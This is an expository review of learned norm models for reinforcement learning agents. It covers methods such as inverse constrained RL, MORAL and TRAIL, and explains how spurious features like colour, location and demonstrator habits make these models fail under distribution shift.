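# Spurious correlates in learned norm models and their failure under distribution shift

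## What is a learned norm model, and when is a feature spurious?

A learned norm model is a component of an artificial agent that learns from examples to estimate how severely a behaviour violates a social or safety norm. Designers use the estimate to steer the agent away from violations while it does another task. A norm model can come to depend on features that merely accompanied violations in its training data, such as the colour of an object or the place where the violations happened. This dependence does little visible damage while those features and the violations keep occurring together. When they no longer do, the model penalises harmless acts and lets harmful ones through.

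Most of these agents learn by reinforcement learning. At each step the agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule that maps states to actions, usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward over time, with later rewards counting for somewhat less. The designer therefore shapes the agent's behavior mainly through the reward. An agent that earns a point for each parcel it delivers will learn to deliver parcels, but that reward gives it no reason to walk around a vase that stands on the shortest route.

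A norm here is a shared expectation about which behaviour is permitted, separate from what the task rewards. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) formalises it as a function that takes an agent's history of behaviour and returns 0 for compliance or 1 for violation. Such a function is often hard to write by hand. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) give the example of merging onto a highway, where the acceptable gap between cars shrinks in slow, dense traffic and good weather, and grows when cars move fast in bad weather. Drivers know this but can't state it as a formula.

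*Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) compares two agents in a game between a pedestrian and a vehicle, one trained on task reward alone and the other with extra reward terms for social norms. Only the agent with the extra terms coordinated the way successful human players do. Its designers specified those terms themselves, which is feasible for one small game, but learned norm models are for cases where nobody can specify the norms directly.

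### Forms of norm model

Examples of norm-following can come from the behaviour of a person or agent, called the demonstrator. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function under which the demonstrator's behaviour would be the best choice. According to the systematic review *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), this is one of the two approaches researchers most often use to make reinforcement learning agents behave ethically. The other is multi-objective reinforcement learning, which gives the ethical requirement its own reward, separate from the main one.

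Inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers a constraint, rather than a reward, from expert behavior. Liu and colleagues illustrate it with a grid in which an unconstrained agent heads straight for its goal while the expert takes a less direct path. The method infers that the cells the agent crossed and the expert avoided are off limits, retrains the agent under that constraint, and repeats until the agent's path matches the expert's. The result is a cost for each state and action, with a threshold that the expected total cost must not exceed. These methods usually take the task reward as known, because demonstrations alone are not enough to identify the norm.

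A norm model can also be a plain classifier. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) gave each agent in a group a network that predicts whether the group would punish the behaviour in view. The network learns from a public record of every opportunity one agent had to punish another, including what the potential punisher observed and whether it punished. Each agent earns a bonus for punishing others in line with the network's prediction, but the prediction does not directly penalise the agent's own violations. The punishments from other agents discourage those.

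People who cannot demonstrate a norm can often still compare two cases. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) used comparisons to train a language model by reinforcement learning from human feedback. Crowdworkers marked a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, and they ranked pairs of responses separately for helpfulness and for harmlessness. The researchers used the harmlessness rankings and the safety marks to train a cost model to score harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below.

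### The combined objective

The standard way to put a norm model to work is to subtract its output from the task reward, the signal for getting the job done. With r(s, a) for the task reward in state s after action a, and ĉ(s, a) for the predicted violation, the agent maximises the total over time of

r(s, a) − λ · ĉ(s, a)

The number λ, zero or larger, sets how much task reward the agent should give up to avoid one unit of predicted violation. Suppose a delivery has a reward of 1 and the only quick route has a predicted violation of 0.8. At λ = 1, delivering by that route still gives a net reward of 0.2, so the agent does it. At λ = 2, the net reward is −0.6, so a well-trained agent finds another route or does not deliver the parcel.

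The formula follows from a more natural goal, which is to maximise reward while keeping the expected cost below a limit d. The Lagrangian method turns this into a single objective, r − λ(c − d), which is the form in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025). Since λd does not depend on the agent's behaviour, this is equivalent to maximising r − λc for any given λ. λ can also change during training. Dai and colleagues alternate between updating the language model and updating λ, which rises when the average predicted cost is over the limit and falls when it is under. They do this because a fixed λ risks overweighting one side, and a model that refuses every request is harmless but useless. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) makes the same trade-off during text generation, leaving the model's weights frozen.

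Tuning λ cannot fix a norm model that relies on the wrong feature, because all of these methods use predicted violations. If the model assigns a harmful act a cost of zero, then λ · ĉ is zero however large λ is, and a rule that adjusts λ automatically will treat the constraint as satisfied. If the model assigns a high cost to a harmless act, raising λ only makes the agent avoid that act more strongly.

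### MORAL and the Delivery gridworld

For example, *MORAL* (Multi-Objective Reinforced Active Learning; Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022) combines a hand-written task reward with norms learned from several demonstrators. Its larger test environment, Delivery, is a 16 × 16 grid with a random layout and a limit of 50 time steps. The task reward depends only on deliveries, and the agent earns +1 at each of 12 delivery cells. The grid also holds 12 people who need help, 12 dirty tiles that the agent can clean, and 8 vases that break if it steps on them. The norms come from two sets of demonstrations, one by an artificial agent trained to help people and the other by one trained to clean tiles. Both agents were also trained to avoid the vases.

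MORAL turns each demonstrator's behaviour into one reward component by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a method from Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It trains two networks against each other:

1. The current policy π acts in the environment and produces its own trajectories.
2. A discriminator learns to tell the demonstrator's steps from the policy's. It has a fixed form, D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π), in which f(s, a) is the learned function and π is the probability that the policy gives to the action.
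3. The policy trains on the reward log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π. It earns more by producing steps that pass for the demonstrator's.
4. The cycle repeats until the discriminator can hardly separate the two, and f then serves as the learned reward.

The discriminator profits from any feature that separates the two sets of steps, whether or not it has anything to do with the norm.

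The next stage sets the weights. MORAL stacks the task reward and the learned components into a vector r and scores a trajectory τ by w · r(τ), where w holds one non-negative weight per component. It starts with every admissible w equally likely. It then asks an expert which of two trajectories is better and updates the probabilities, assuming that the expert prefers τ₁ to τ₂ with probability exp(w · r(τ₁)) / (exp(w · r(τ₁)) + exp(w · r(τ₂))). The algorithm chooses pairs whose answers should rule out as many of the remaining weights as possible. Between questions, the agent trains on the average weights. In Delivery, the expert was scripted to prefer various ratios of delivering, helping and cleaning, and 25 questions were enough to bring most of the resulting agents close to the requested ratio. Agents broke more vases when the preferences favoured deliveries, as expected from a low λ. MORAL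 adds rewards where the combined objective subtracts a penalty, but the two are equivalent with the sign reversed, and λ corresponds to the weight on a norm component divided by the weight on the task.

In a further experiment, the scripted expert always preferred the trajectory that broke more vases. The agent still broke fewer as training went on, because both learned components penalised breakage and the expert's answers could only shift weight between them. Peschl and colleagues count this as protection against malicious feedback, which it is if the components are right. But if both components had learned to penalise some irrelevant feature, no choice of weights between them would remove the penalty.

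Peschl and colleagues did not test MORAL outside its training distribution. Each evaluation grid is new but comes from the same random generator as the training grids. The agent's input is a set of binary layers, one per type of object, so vases have no colour. They are placed at random, so position is not a lasting cue to them either. A norm model therefore has few misleading cues to pick up in Delivery, and success there is weak evidence about settings that have many. Peschl and colleagues found that optimising a fresh policy on the learned rewards lowered performance, and concluded that the rewards were entangled with the states the original policy had visited.

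Later work has not filled the gap. Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LEMUR*, ran MORAL on four simulated control tasks as a baseline for their own method. In a hopping-robot task, its returns peaked partway through training and then declined steadily. They link this to reward functions that stay frozen while the policy moves into states the demonstrations did not cover. That is plausible, but they did not isolate the cause. MORAL learned new rewards for each task, so nothing carried over between settings. Fu and colleagues ran a transfer test on adversarial inverse reinforcement learning itself, in a maze whose open route moved from the left side to the right. Rewards that depended on both state and action kept favouring the old route after it was blocked, and only a reward that depended on state alone consistently brought the agent to the goal. That test changed how the environment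 works but did not examine which features accompany a violation.

### Causal features and spurious correlates

Suppose that in a version of Delivery with colours, nearly all the vases are blue and nearly all the harmless boxes are grey. We can find out which features matter to the norm by changing one and holding the others fixed. Stepping on a vase is still a violation if the vase is repainted grey, but not if it is replaced with an unbreakable copy that looks identical. Fragility is a causal feature because it makes the act a violation, so changing it alone changes the verdict. Blueness is a spurious correlate because it coincides with violations in the training data but does not make anything a violation. The original vase and the repainted one form a counterfactual pair, two examples that differ in a single feature. If a norm model's prediction changes between them, the model relies on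 colour. Adding such pairs to the training data, so that colour no longer predicts the label, is called counterfactual augmentation.

A causal feature can look like background. In the merging example, weather is causal because it changes the verdict on the same gap between the same cars at the same speed. A spurious correlate can also be excellent evidence. Vinitsky and colleagues mention a child with chocolate on its face, whom one can suspect of stealing a cookie without having seen the theft. Washing the child's face would not undo the theft, and the chocolate is informative only as long as thieves are messy and innocent children are clean. The test also assumes that people agree on the verdict. Where a community is divided over a norm, a feature may be causal for some members and irrelevant to the rest.

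Reliance on spurious correlates has several names, depending on where it shows up. Causal confusion is a learner's reliance on features that predict an expert's actions or labels without causing them. Reward misidentification occurs when a learned reward scores well on held-out data but produces bad behaviour when an agent optimises it. In goal misgeneralization, an agent stays competent in new conditions but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

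Distribution shift, a difference between the conditions of training and those of use, exposes the problem. *OoD-Bench* (2021) distinguishes two kinds, and *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) summarizes the difference. Under diversity shift, the inputs come from a region that training never covered, while the process that generates the data stays the same. An example is a glass sculpture in a grid that previously held only vases and boxes. Under correlation shift, spurious correlations in the training data weaken or reverse.

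Correlation shift is the kind that matters most for spurious correlates. Suppose training includes 100 vases, 95 of them blue, and 100 boxes, 95 of them grey. A model that judges by colour alone is right 95% of the time. If half of the vases and half of the boxes are blue instead, the same model is right 50% of the time, although no new object or colour has appeared. The distinction between the two kinds of shift matters in practice because most algorithms in the *OoD-Bench* experiments did not do equally well on both. A norm model that copes with unfamiliar objects may still fail when familiar ones change colour.

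### False alarms and misses

After the shift, the colour-based model flags 50 harmless blue boxes, which are false alarms, and passes 50 fragile grey vases, which are misses. A false alarm in Delivery causes a detour or an undelivered parcel, and an operator who looks at the delivery count may notice. A miss breaks a vase permanently and leaves no trace in the model's own output. False alarms can also harm people, for example when the agent avoids someone who needs help. Where the norm model guides punishment, as in the system of Vinitsky and colleagues, a false alarm means punishing someone who did nothing wrong.

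If a designer can put numbers on the loss from a false alarm, F, and the loss from a miss, M, then flagging an act is worthwhile when the probability that it is a violation exceeds F / (F + M). If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.1. But the colour-based model learned its probabilities from the training mix, where 5 of every 100 grey objects were vases, so it gives every grey object a probability of 0.05 and misses all the grey vases, even at this cautious threshold. To catch them, the designer would have to set the threshold below 0.05, and the model would then flag every object on the grid.

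## Why do demonstrations of good behaviour leave the norm undetermined?

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning, also called inverse constraint learning, treats higher-reward behaviour that an expert passes up as forbidden. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two bridges to a goal. The lower bridge is on the shorter route, but in the real world a lion occupies it, so the expert takes the upper one. The simulator contains no lion, so only the expert's detour can teach the agent to avoid the lower bridge. The learned norm works while the lion stays there, but it is about a place, so if the lion moves to the upper bridge, the agent will walk into it.

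An expert can also avoid an action for reasons that have nothing to do with a norm. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) studies demonstrations given under restrictions that prevent smooth movement along several axes at once. It reports that a robot arm took 100 seconds to complete a pick-and-place task when it imitated such demonstrations, and 12 seconds with a method that could go beyond them. An inverse constraint learner given the same demonstrations might well infer that moving quickly is forbidden.

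### The game between a policy and a constraint

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, express the inference as a game between two optimisation procedures, which they call the policy player and the constraint player. Let J(π, f) be the expected total of a function f over one run of policy π. With r and λ as in the combined objective, π_E for the expert's policy and c for a candidate constraint, the game is

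max over c and λ > 0, min over π: J(π_E, r − λc) − J(π, r − λc)

The quantity is the expert's lead over the learner on the combined objective. The policy player makes the lead as small as possible by finding a policy that does well on r − λc. The constraint player makes it as large as possible by putting costs where the learner goes and the expert does not. In practice the procedure runs as follows:

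1. Start with some constraint from a fixed class of candidates.
2. Train a policy to earn as much task reward as it can, while its expected cost under the current constraint stays at or below the expert's.
3. Pick the constraint that charges the policies trained so far as much as possible relative to the expert, with a regularising term that stabilises the choice from round to round.
4. Repeat, and keep the constraint that does best on validation data.

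In Kim and colleagues' implementation, step 3 trains a network to output 1 on the learner's states and −1 on the expert's, which makes the network close to an ordinary classifier.

At least one constraint in the sequence provably leads to a policy that earns at least as much as the expert and breaks the true norm only slightly more often. The excess shrinks towards zero as the rounds continue. This guarantee is useful, but it covers only the task the demonstrations came from, so a constraint can satisfy it and still be wrong about every place the task does not involve.

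### How "do not break vases" becomes "keep out of the kitchen"

A small flat has a hallway, a study and a kitchen. An expert has to carry a parcel from the front door to the study, and the norm is not to step on vases. The straight route crosses a cell with a vase on it, so the expert walks around the vase. A second vase stands in the kitchen, which the expert never enters because it is a dead end and the task gives no reason to go there.

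Now train the first policy with no constraint. Researchers commonly add an entropy bonus, a reward for keeping actions somewhat random, so the policy occasionally wanders. Suppose that in 100 runs it steps on the hallway vase in 60. In 5 other runs it steps onto one kitchen cell, and in 1 of those 5 the cell holds the second vase. The constraint player can then compare these candidates, each of which charges 1 for entering a forbidden cell:

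| Candidate norm | Expert's cost per run | Wandering policy's cost per run | Result when a new task leads into the kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the hallway vase | 0 | 0.60 | The agent may break the kitchen vase (a miss) |
| Avoid both vases | 0 | 0.61 | The agent behaves correctly |
| Avoid the hallway vase and the whole kitchen | 0 | 0.65 | The agent cannot fetch a cup (a false alarm) |

The candidate norm that forbids entering the kitchen is selected because it best separates the two sets of behaviour. Kim and colleagues note more generally that a policy with an entropy bonus puts some probability on every state it can reach, so the constraint player has an incentive to forbid every state the expert did not visit.

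Removing the randomness does not help, because a purely reward-driven policy walks straight over the hallway vase in every run and never visits the kitchen. All three candidates then give it a penalty of 1 and the expert a penalty of 0, so they tie. As Kim and colleagues note, when two constraints differ only on states the expert never visits, it is unclear how to choose between them. More runs of the same task would not break the tie either. The choice then depends on the regulariser, how the network happens to extrapolate, or chance.

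Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, give a formula for the extreme case. If the learner visits state s with frequency ρ_L(s) and the expert visits it with frequency ρ_E(s), the best possible classifier between them assigns the cost

c(s) = log(ρ_L(s) / ρ_E(s))

The cost is infinite wherever the expert never goes and the learner sometimes does. It depends only on how often each of them visits a place, so the expert's reason for staying away doesn't affect it. A network that takes inputs besides position could also assign the cost to the kitchen's white tiles.

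### Demonstrations from several tasks

Kim and colleagues' remedy is to learn one constraint from several tasks in the same environment. Each task i has its own known reward, expert and policy, and the constraint player chooses a single c for the sum of all the games:

max over c, min over π₁ … π_K, max over λ₁ … λ_K > 0: Σᵢ [J(π_Eⁱ, rᵢ − λᵢc) − J(πᵢ, rᵢ − λᵢc)]

Their algorithm also discards any constraint under which one of the experts has a positive expected cost. In the flat, a second task of fetching a cup from the kitchen removes the candidate that closes the whole room. If the kitchen vase stands on the direct path to the cup, the expert's detour around it also favours the correct norm over the one that protects only the hallway vase. If the vase stands in a far corner, the demonstrations don't distinguish between those two norms.

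Kim and colleagues give a geometric condition for how many tasks would determine the norm completely. Each policy can be described by a list of numbers, one for each state–action pair, that gives how often the policy takes that action in that state. The expected cost is the sum of these frequencies multiplied by the costs of the pairs. All policies that use up exactly the permitted cost therefore lie on a flat surface in the space of such lists, and the true constraint c* is the direction perpendicular to it. Fixing a flat surface in d dimensions takes d independent points, so the learner needs as many experts as there are state–action pairs, |S||A|. Each expert must be optimal for its own task, and no expert's behaviour may be a mixture of the others'. For every expert, there must also be a policy that breaks the norm and earns a higher reward. Under these conditions the demonstrations determine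 c* up to its scale.

This condition is very demanding. A flat with 25 cells and a robot with four moves requires 100 such experts. A bare 16 × 16 grid like the one in Delivery requires 1,024, and more once each arrangement of vases and people is counted as a separate state. The condition also excludes the boundary of the set of possible policies, so every expert must sometimes take every available action in every reachable state. An expert who never steps on a vase fails this requirement, so no set of experts can meet the condition for an absolute prohibition, where costs are zero or positive and the permitted total is zero.

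Kim and colleagues do not think this matters much in practice. They regard exact recovery as too strong a goal, because an agent needs the right constraint only in the places its tasks give it reason to visit. They show that if tasks are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, a constraint learned from enough of them will perform well on average on new tasks from that distribution. The number required grows with the square of the length of a run, the inverse square of the tolerated error, and the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints. This seems the right target for a robot whose work stays the same, but it offers little protection under distribution shift. If one task in a thousand leads into the kitchen, a constraint that forbids entering the kitchen can look nearly perfect on average, but it will fail badly when the robot's owner starts asking for cups.

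### What the multi-task experiments found

The single-task experiments used a simulated four-legged robot, the Ant, with a speed limit of 0.75 in one case and a boundary on its position in the other. The method learned each constraint from 20 trajectories of expert agents trained with the true constraint. After ten rounds, the learned limit differed from the true one by 0.006 for speed and by less than 0.001 for position. Kim and colleagues' implementation of an earlier method, by Chou and colleagues, was off by 0.246 and 0.311. The new method's results are good, but the designers allowed only a linear function of speed or of position, so the network had no other feature to use.

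Their maze experiment is closer to the kitchen problem. The Ant could walk through the maze's walls at a cost of 1 per step, and the constraint was a deep network that had to learn where the walls were. There were ten goals, each with two starting positions. A network trained on one goal learned spurious walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Combining ten separate networks, one per goal, did not give a sensible maze either, whether by averaging their outputs or taking the maximum. A single network trained on all ten goals approximately recovered the maze, and its policies matched the experts' reward and violations within one round.

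The comparison supports pooling the data rather than merging separately learned constraints. But the experiment scored the policies on the same ten tasks that supplied the demonstrations, so it did not measure performance on a new goal. The walls also stayed in one place, so position was the right feature to learn.

Pooling helps only if the tasks happen to cover the relevant places, so later work chooses the demonstrations deliberately. For each example task, *DEMONSTRATE* (2025) collects equal numbers of demonstrations where avoiding the unsafe region changes the best path and where it does not. In the flat, that would mean some runs with the vase in the way and some with it elsewhere. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) automates the choice. Its algorithm tracks where the constraint is uncertain and selects start and goal states for new demonstrations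 that should reduce the uncertainty. Both approaches need an expert available to give the extra runs.

### Counting only the alternatives that pay better

Another way to avoid closing the kitchen is to be stricter about what counts as evidence. The expert's absence from a place means something only if going there would have paid. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, build this into the training data. They learn a model of the robot's movement from safe demonstrations, make small random changes to the expert's actions, and use the model to predict what would have happened. If a changed trajectory would have earned more than the expert's, they train the constraint to mark it as unsafe. They prove that such a trajectory must break the constraint at some step, provided that the expert is optimal and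 the predictions are exact. A side trip into the kitchen earns less than the direct walk to the study, so it would not get the label. (Zhang and colleagues call these trajectories counterfactual, but they vary the behaviour, whereas a counterfactual pair varies one feature of the situation.)

In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the predicted and true unsafe regions averaged 0.707, where 1 is a perfect match. ICSDICE, the main earlier method for learning constraints from fixed data, reached 0.425, and an adapted imitation method reached 0.379, although both had extra data that could include violations. However, Zhang and colleagues marked the highest-scoring 15% of positions as unsafe for every method, so all the predicted regions were the same size. The score therefore shows whether a method puts the forbidden region in the right place, but gives little evidence of whether the region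 is too large.

On five harder control tasks, the learned constraint cut violations by 34.6% to 96.8% compared with ICSDICE. In one, a version of the Ant task, violating steps fell from 87.5 to 2.8 per 1,000, while the average task reward fell from 1,257 to 1,130. The method's weakest point is probably that it needs a known task reward. If the expert avoids a shortcut because of noise, and the assumed reward leaves out the expert's dislike of noise, the shortcut appears to offer a higher reward than the expert's route, so the method marks it as unsafe. The norm remains as undetermined as before in places that no higher-reward alternative reaches.

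### Moving a learned constraint to another robot or task

If a learned constraint has absorbed the details of one task, its errors should show when another agent uses it. Early evidence comes from Anwar and colleagues, who in 2021 learned a constraint from the Ant robot, which was not allowed to go further back than a certain line. They then transferred the constraint to a simple point-like robot with a different reward, for circling the origin, and to an Ant with two of its legs disabled. Only agents that used the constraint from their own method reached expert-level reward. Two simpler methods, a plain classifier and a variant of adversarial imitation, produced agents with no violations, but these agents earned less than one trained without any constraint because the learned constraints forbade too much. On the original robot, the imitation variant had done as well as Anwar and colleagues'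 method, so the fault only became visible after the transfer.

The method probably benefited from a penalty that favours forbidding as little as possible. It probably also helped that, for the point-like robot, the researchers fed the constraint only the x and y coordinates, and so decided by hand which features could matter.

*Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (Jang, Song and Park, 2023) examines how the original task can affect the learned norm. The method learns one total reward from the demonstrations, attributes as much of it as possible to the task, and keeps the remainder as the constraint. In the main test, a simulated tray had to carry an object without letting it tilt more than 15 degrees. The method was trained on 32 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object and tested in 6,000 environments with three types of object. Its success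 rate reached 89.1%, up to 72% above the next best method, by Anwar and colleagues. Several earlier methods succeeded much less often when the object was new.

A separate test on simple reaching tasks suggests why. The constraints from the earlier methods correlated strongly with the true task reward, while Jang and colleagues' constraint hardly did. An agent that adopts a constraint mixed with the old reward is still pushed towards the old goal. Jang and colleagues' method also worked on a real robot arm, which learned with a bar and then carried a T-shaped object. Here too, though, the designers chose the features that defined the task. The inputs were positions, angles, velocities and forces, so the tests could not show what happens when a feature such as colour accompanies violations in training and later stops doing so.

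More recent work has moved to constraints on the order of events. For *ILCL* (2025), the violation rate averaged 7.8% with a standard deviation of 8.7, so some tasks must have gone much worse than others. The reward averaged 0.86, on a scale where values above 1 indicate that the agent is neglecting the constraint. In *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked whether it would be simpler to fold the constraint into the reward than to learn it separately. They report that this simplification involves a trade-off with generalisation.

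Qadri and colleagues show that one obstacle to transfer would remain even with ideal demonstrations. A careful driver avoids hitting trees, and also avoids every state from which hitting a tree has become inevitable, such as heading for one too fast to stop. Safe demonstrations contain neither kind of state, so they cannot be used to separate the two. The learned constraint therefore covers both kinds, and the size of the combined set depends on the vehicle. They trained constraints on about 200 tasks for a simulated car with strong steering and speed control and for one with weak control. The learned constraints resembled the theoretical sets, and the weaker car's was larger. They also derive that transferring a constraint from a very agile vehicle to a less agile one causes no excess caution, while transferring one from a clumsy vehicle to an agile one makes the new vehicle avoid states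 it could handle safely.

They suggest collecting demonstrations from vehicles with different dynamics, learning a constraint for each, and forbidding only the states that all of the constraints forbid. They have not tested this. It should remove restrictions that come from one vehicle's limits, but if any one of the learned constraints misses a real hazard, the combined constraint will permit it.

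## How do appearance, location and demonstrator identity get into a norm model?

A constraint learned from a clumsy vehicle partly reflects the vehicle's limits, because those limits shape every demonstration. Norm models also learn other accidental features of the examples, including how things looked during recording, where the examples took place, and who supplied them.

### Appearance

Appearance gets into a norm model through the discriminator, which only has to tell the demonstrator's steps from the learner's. If the demonstrator's camera images are slightly darker than the learner's, the discriminator can separate them perfectly by brightness alone.

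Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, studied this failure in simulated robot arms that learned from camera images. They built on generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a close relative of the method in MORAL. In their version, the learner's reward for a camera frame is −log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the frame came from the expert. A frame with D = 0.5 gets a reward of 0.69, and one with D = 0.01 gets 0.01. If the discriminator can identify every learner frame by its brightness, the learner gets about 0.01 per frame whatever it does, so the reward no longer distinguishes good behaviour from bad.

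The problem grows as the learner improves. At first the learner moves nothing like the expert, so the discriminator can tell them apart by their behaviour. Once the learner moves as the expert does, only irrelevant differences remain, and further training pushes the discriminator to rely on those. The learner can't remove some of them, such as the lighting or the objects' starting positions, however well it behaves.

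For each task, Żołna and colleagues collected 100 demonstrations from people operating the arm by remote control. The arm earned one point for every step on which the task was solved, up to 200. Plain GAIL failed on four tasks with no deliberately added correlate. A stronger baseline stopped each learner episode soon after it began to look successful, which kept success rare in the learner's data so the discriminator could still use it to tell the learner from the demonstrators. All the discriminators trained on images with randomly altered brightness, contrast, saturation and framing.

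In one experiment the expert's gripper was a different shade from the learner's, as it might be after months of wear. The baseline got worse at lifting a block, despite the random colour changes. In another experiment the grippers matched, but the researchers added two irrelevant blocks. The baseline's best reward fell from about 165 to about 30, because its discriminator had memorised the blocks' starting positions in all 100 demonstrations and could identify an expert episode by its layout.

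Two checks support this diagnosis. The baseline did much better when the learner's training episodes began from layouts taken from the demonstrations. The baseline's discriminator also scored 25 newly recorded demonstrations below 0.5, while its scores for the training demonstrations approached 1, so it was classifying expert behaviour as the learner's. A norm model with the same fault would penalise people who followed the norm in a room it had not been trained on.

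Żołna and colleagues also tested how well an agent learns from such a reward by giving 1 to every expert frame and 0 to every learner frame. The agent could still learn a little because its training memory included the demonstrations. On plain lifting it reached about half the reward of their own method, and with the extra blocks it averaged less than 5 points out of 200.

### The 2019 remedy

Ordinary protection against overfitting does not solve this. The discriminator has to read block positions in order to reward lifting the right block, and a general penalty on complexity cannot tell the target block from the other two. Żołna and colleagues' method, TRAIL, instead uses examples of what should not matter:

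1. Collect two constraining sets, one from expert episodes and one from learner episodes, in which only spurious features differ. By default these are the first 10 frames of each episode, before any task behaviour has begun. Frames from a random policy run in both settings also work.
2. Train the discriminator as usual on ordinary expert and learner frames.
3. Check its accuracy on the constraining sets. If it is at least one half, reverse the training objective for those frames, so that the discriminator unlearns whatever separates them. If it is below one half, leave them out of the update.

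With G for the usual GAIL objective, s for ordinary frames and ŝ for constraining frames, the discriminator maximises

G(s_E, s_A) − 1[accuracy(ŝ_E, ŝ_A) ≥ ½] · G(ŝ_E, ŝ_A)

where E marks the expert, A marks the learning agent, and the bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

With the two extra blocks, TRAIL reached about 180 points against the baseline's 30. It also solved the task with the mismatched gripper. When the researchers combined the two changes, TRAIL succeeded with either kind of constraining set, while GAIL made no real progress. TRAIL still needed the altered images, and without them its reward with the extra blocks was only about 10. On plain lifting, where there was less to exploit, it did slightly worse than the baseline, scoring about 155 against 165.

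These experiments measured task success, so they apply to norms only by analogy. TRAIL should help where the correlate is visible from the start of an episode, as the gripper's shade and the layout of the blocks were. It would probably not remove a correlate that appears only halfway along a route, or a demonstrator's habit of keeping to the left, because neither is visible in the early frames. Żołna and colleagues acknowledge that suitable sets may be impossible to construct for some tasks.

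Learning from recordings made in a different environment is still a research problem. *Visually Robust Adversarial Imitation Learning from Videos with Contrastive Learning* (2024) notes that imitation methods assume the expert and the learner share one environment, which is rarely true outside the laboratory. In *Beyond Domain Randomization*, Ramazzina, Giammarino and colleagues (2025) discard most of the appearance before learning starts. For each pixel, they keep only whether its brightness rose or fell by more than a set amount between two frames. This removes much of the effect of lighting and colour, but a norm can depend on colour. If people may cross green floor markings but not red ones of the same brightness, this input would hide the difference. It would also preserve the demonstrator's movements, including any habits.

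### Demonstrator identity

A gripper's shade is part of its appearance, but it also identifies who made the recording. The way a demonstrator moves can identify them too. *KlaskTron-IL* (Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea, 2026) applied GAIL to Klask, a table game in which magnets under the board move the players' pegs. The expert's speed commands stayed within 0.2 metres per second, while the learner's could reach 1.0 and were at that limit on 99.65% of steps. A discriminator could therefore have told them apart by speed alone.

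Sohm and colleagues tested what the discriminator had learned by varying the distance between peg and ball while holding everything else fixed. It consistently rated closer positions as more expert-like, which is sensible, but its output only moved between 0.50 and 0.52. They treat speed as a possible explanation for this weak signal and do not claim to have shown it. There is room for doubt because the discriminator's accuracy was only 55–60%, which is low for a network with such a clean cue available, although the training procedure also froze it whenever it became too accurate on the learner's samples.

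MORAL's design suggests that an expert's habits can also get into a norm model, though Peschl and colleagues did not test this. The reward learned from an expert is higher for anything the expert does more often than the learner, whatever the reason. Suppose an expert keeps to the left half of a corridor 90% of the time, purely from habit, while the learner divides its time evenly. If the learned reward matches the log-ratio of their visit frequencies, the left half scores log(0.9 / 0.5) = 0.59 and the right half log(0.1 / 0.5) = −1.61. Walking on the right then scores 2.2 points less per step than walking on the left, and the model cannot distinguish this kind of penalty from the penalty for stepping on a vase.

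Pooling the demonstrations would dilute the habit. If four more experts used both halves equally, the left half's share would fall to 58% and the difference would shrink from 2.2 to 0.32. But pooling would also dilute a norm that only one expert observed, and MORAL keeps the experts separate so that an operator can choose between their priorities. Changing the weights does not solve the problem either, because turning down one expert's preference for the left half also turns down that expert's concern for vases. MORAL's own demonstrators were artificial agents, so they probably had fewer irrelevant habits than people do.

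Pooling demonstrations can also introduce new spurious correlates. In *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*, Ovinnikov and Buhmann (2023) note that researchers typically combine demonstrations from several sources, and argue that the discriminator then picks up spurious correlations from the mixture. For example, if one person supplied all the kitchen demonstrations, that person's habits would coincide with the kitchen. Ovinnikov and Buhmann add a penalty that favours features whose relation to the label stays the same across sources.

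One test used a navigation task with 10 expert runs, in which different experts passed through different intermediate points. The best of four penalty strengths beat the unpenalised discriminator in seven of eight comparisons, and the unpenalised discriminator beat all four in the eighth. Picking the best of four favours the penalty. The gains were clearer on simulated walking robots, but those results are weaker evidence about differences between demonstrators.

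### Location

In the kitchen example, location entered the norm as a coordinate. The expert never went to a particular place, so the model learned to treat it as forbidden. A model that works from camera images can also pick up location from the background. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an image as a core feature, such as an object's shape and position, combined with a shortcut feature, such as the texture behind it. Real demonstrations are expensive, so datasets contain few backgrounds, and robot policies trained by imitation can use a texture that always accompanies an object as a cue. A norm model trained on footage from a few rooms is vulnerable to the same problem.

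A background's size also makes a model more likely to rely on it. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) trained an image classifier on pictures of a circle and a square, where the colour of each shape gave a clue to the label. When they enlarged the circle to make its availability four times the square's, the classifier relied too heavily on the circle, even when it was the less reliable clue.

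They found a similar effect with Waterbirds, a dataset of birds placed on land or water backgrounds. The type of bird agreed with the label 99% of the time. As the researchers made the background more predictive of the label, accuracy on birds with the wrong background fell much further than it would for a statistically optimal classifier. Accuracy on those images rose when they enlarged the bird, removed patches of the background or removed the background's colour. A norm model may be prone to the same effect, since a vase on a kitchen floor usually covers far fewer pixels than the floor.

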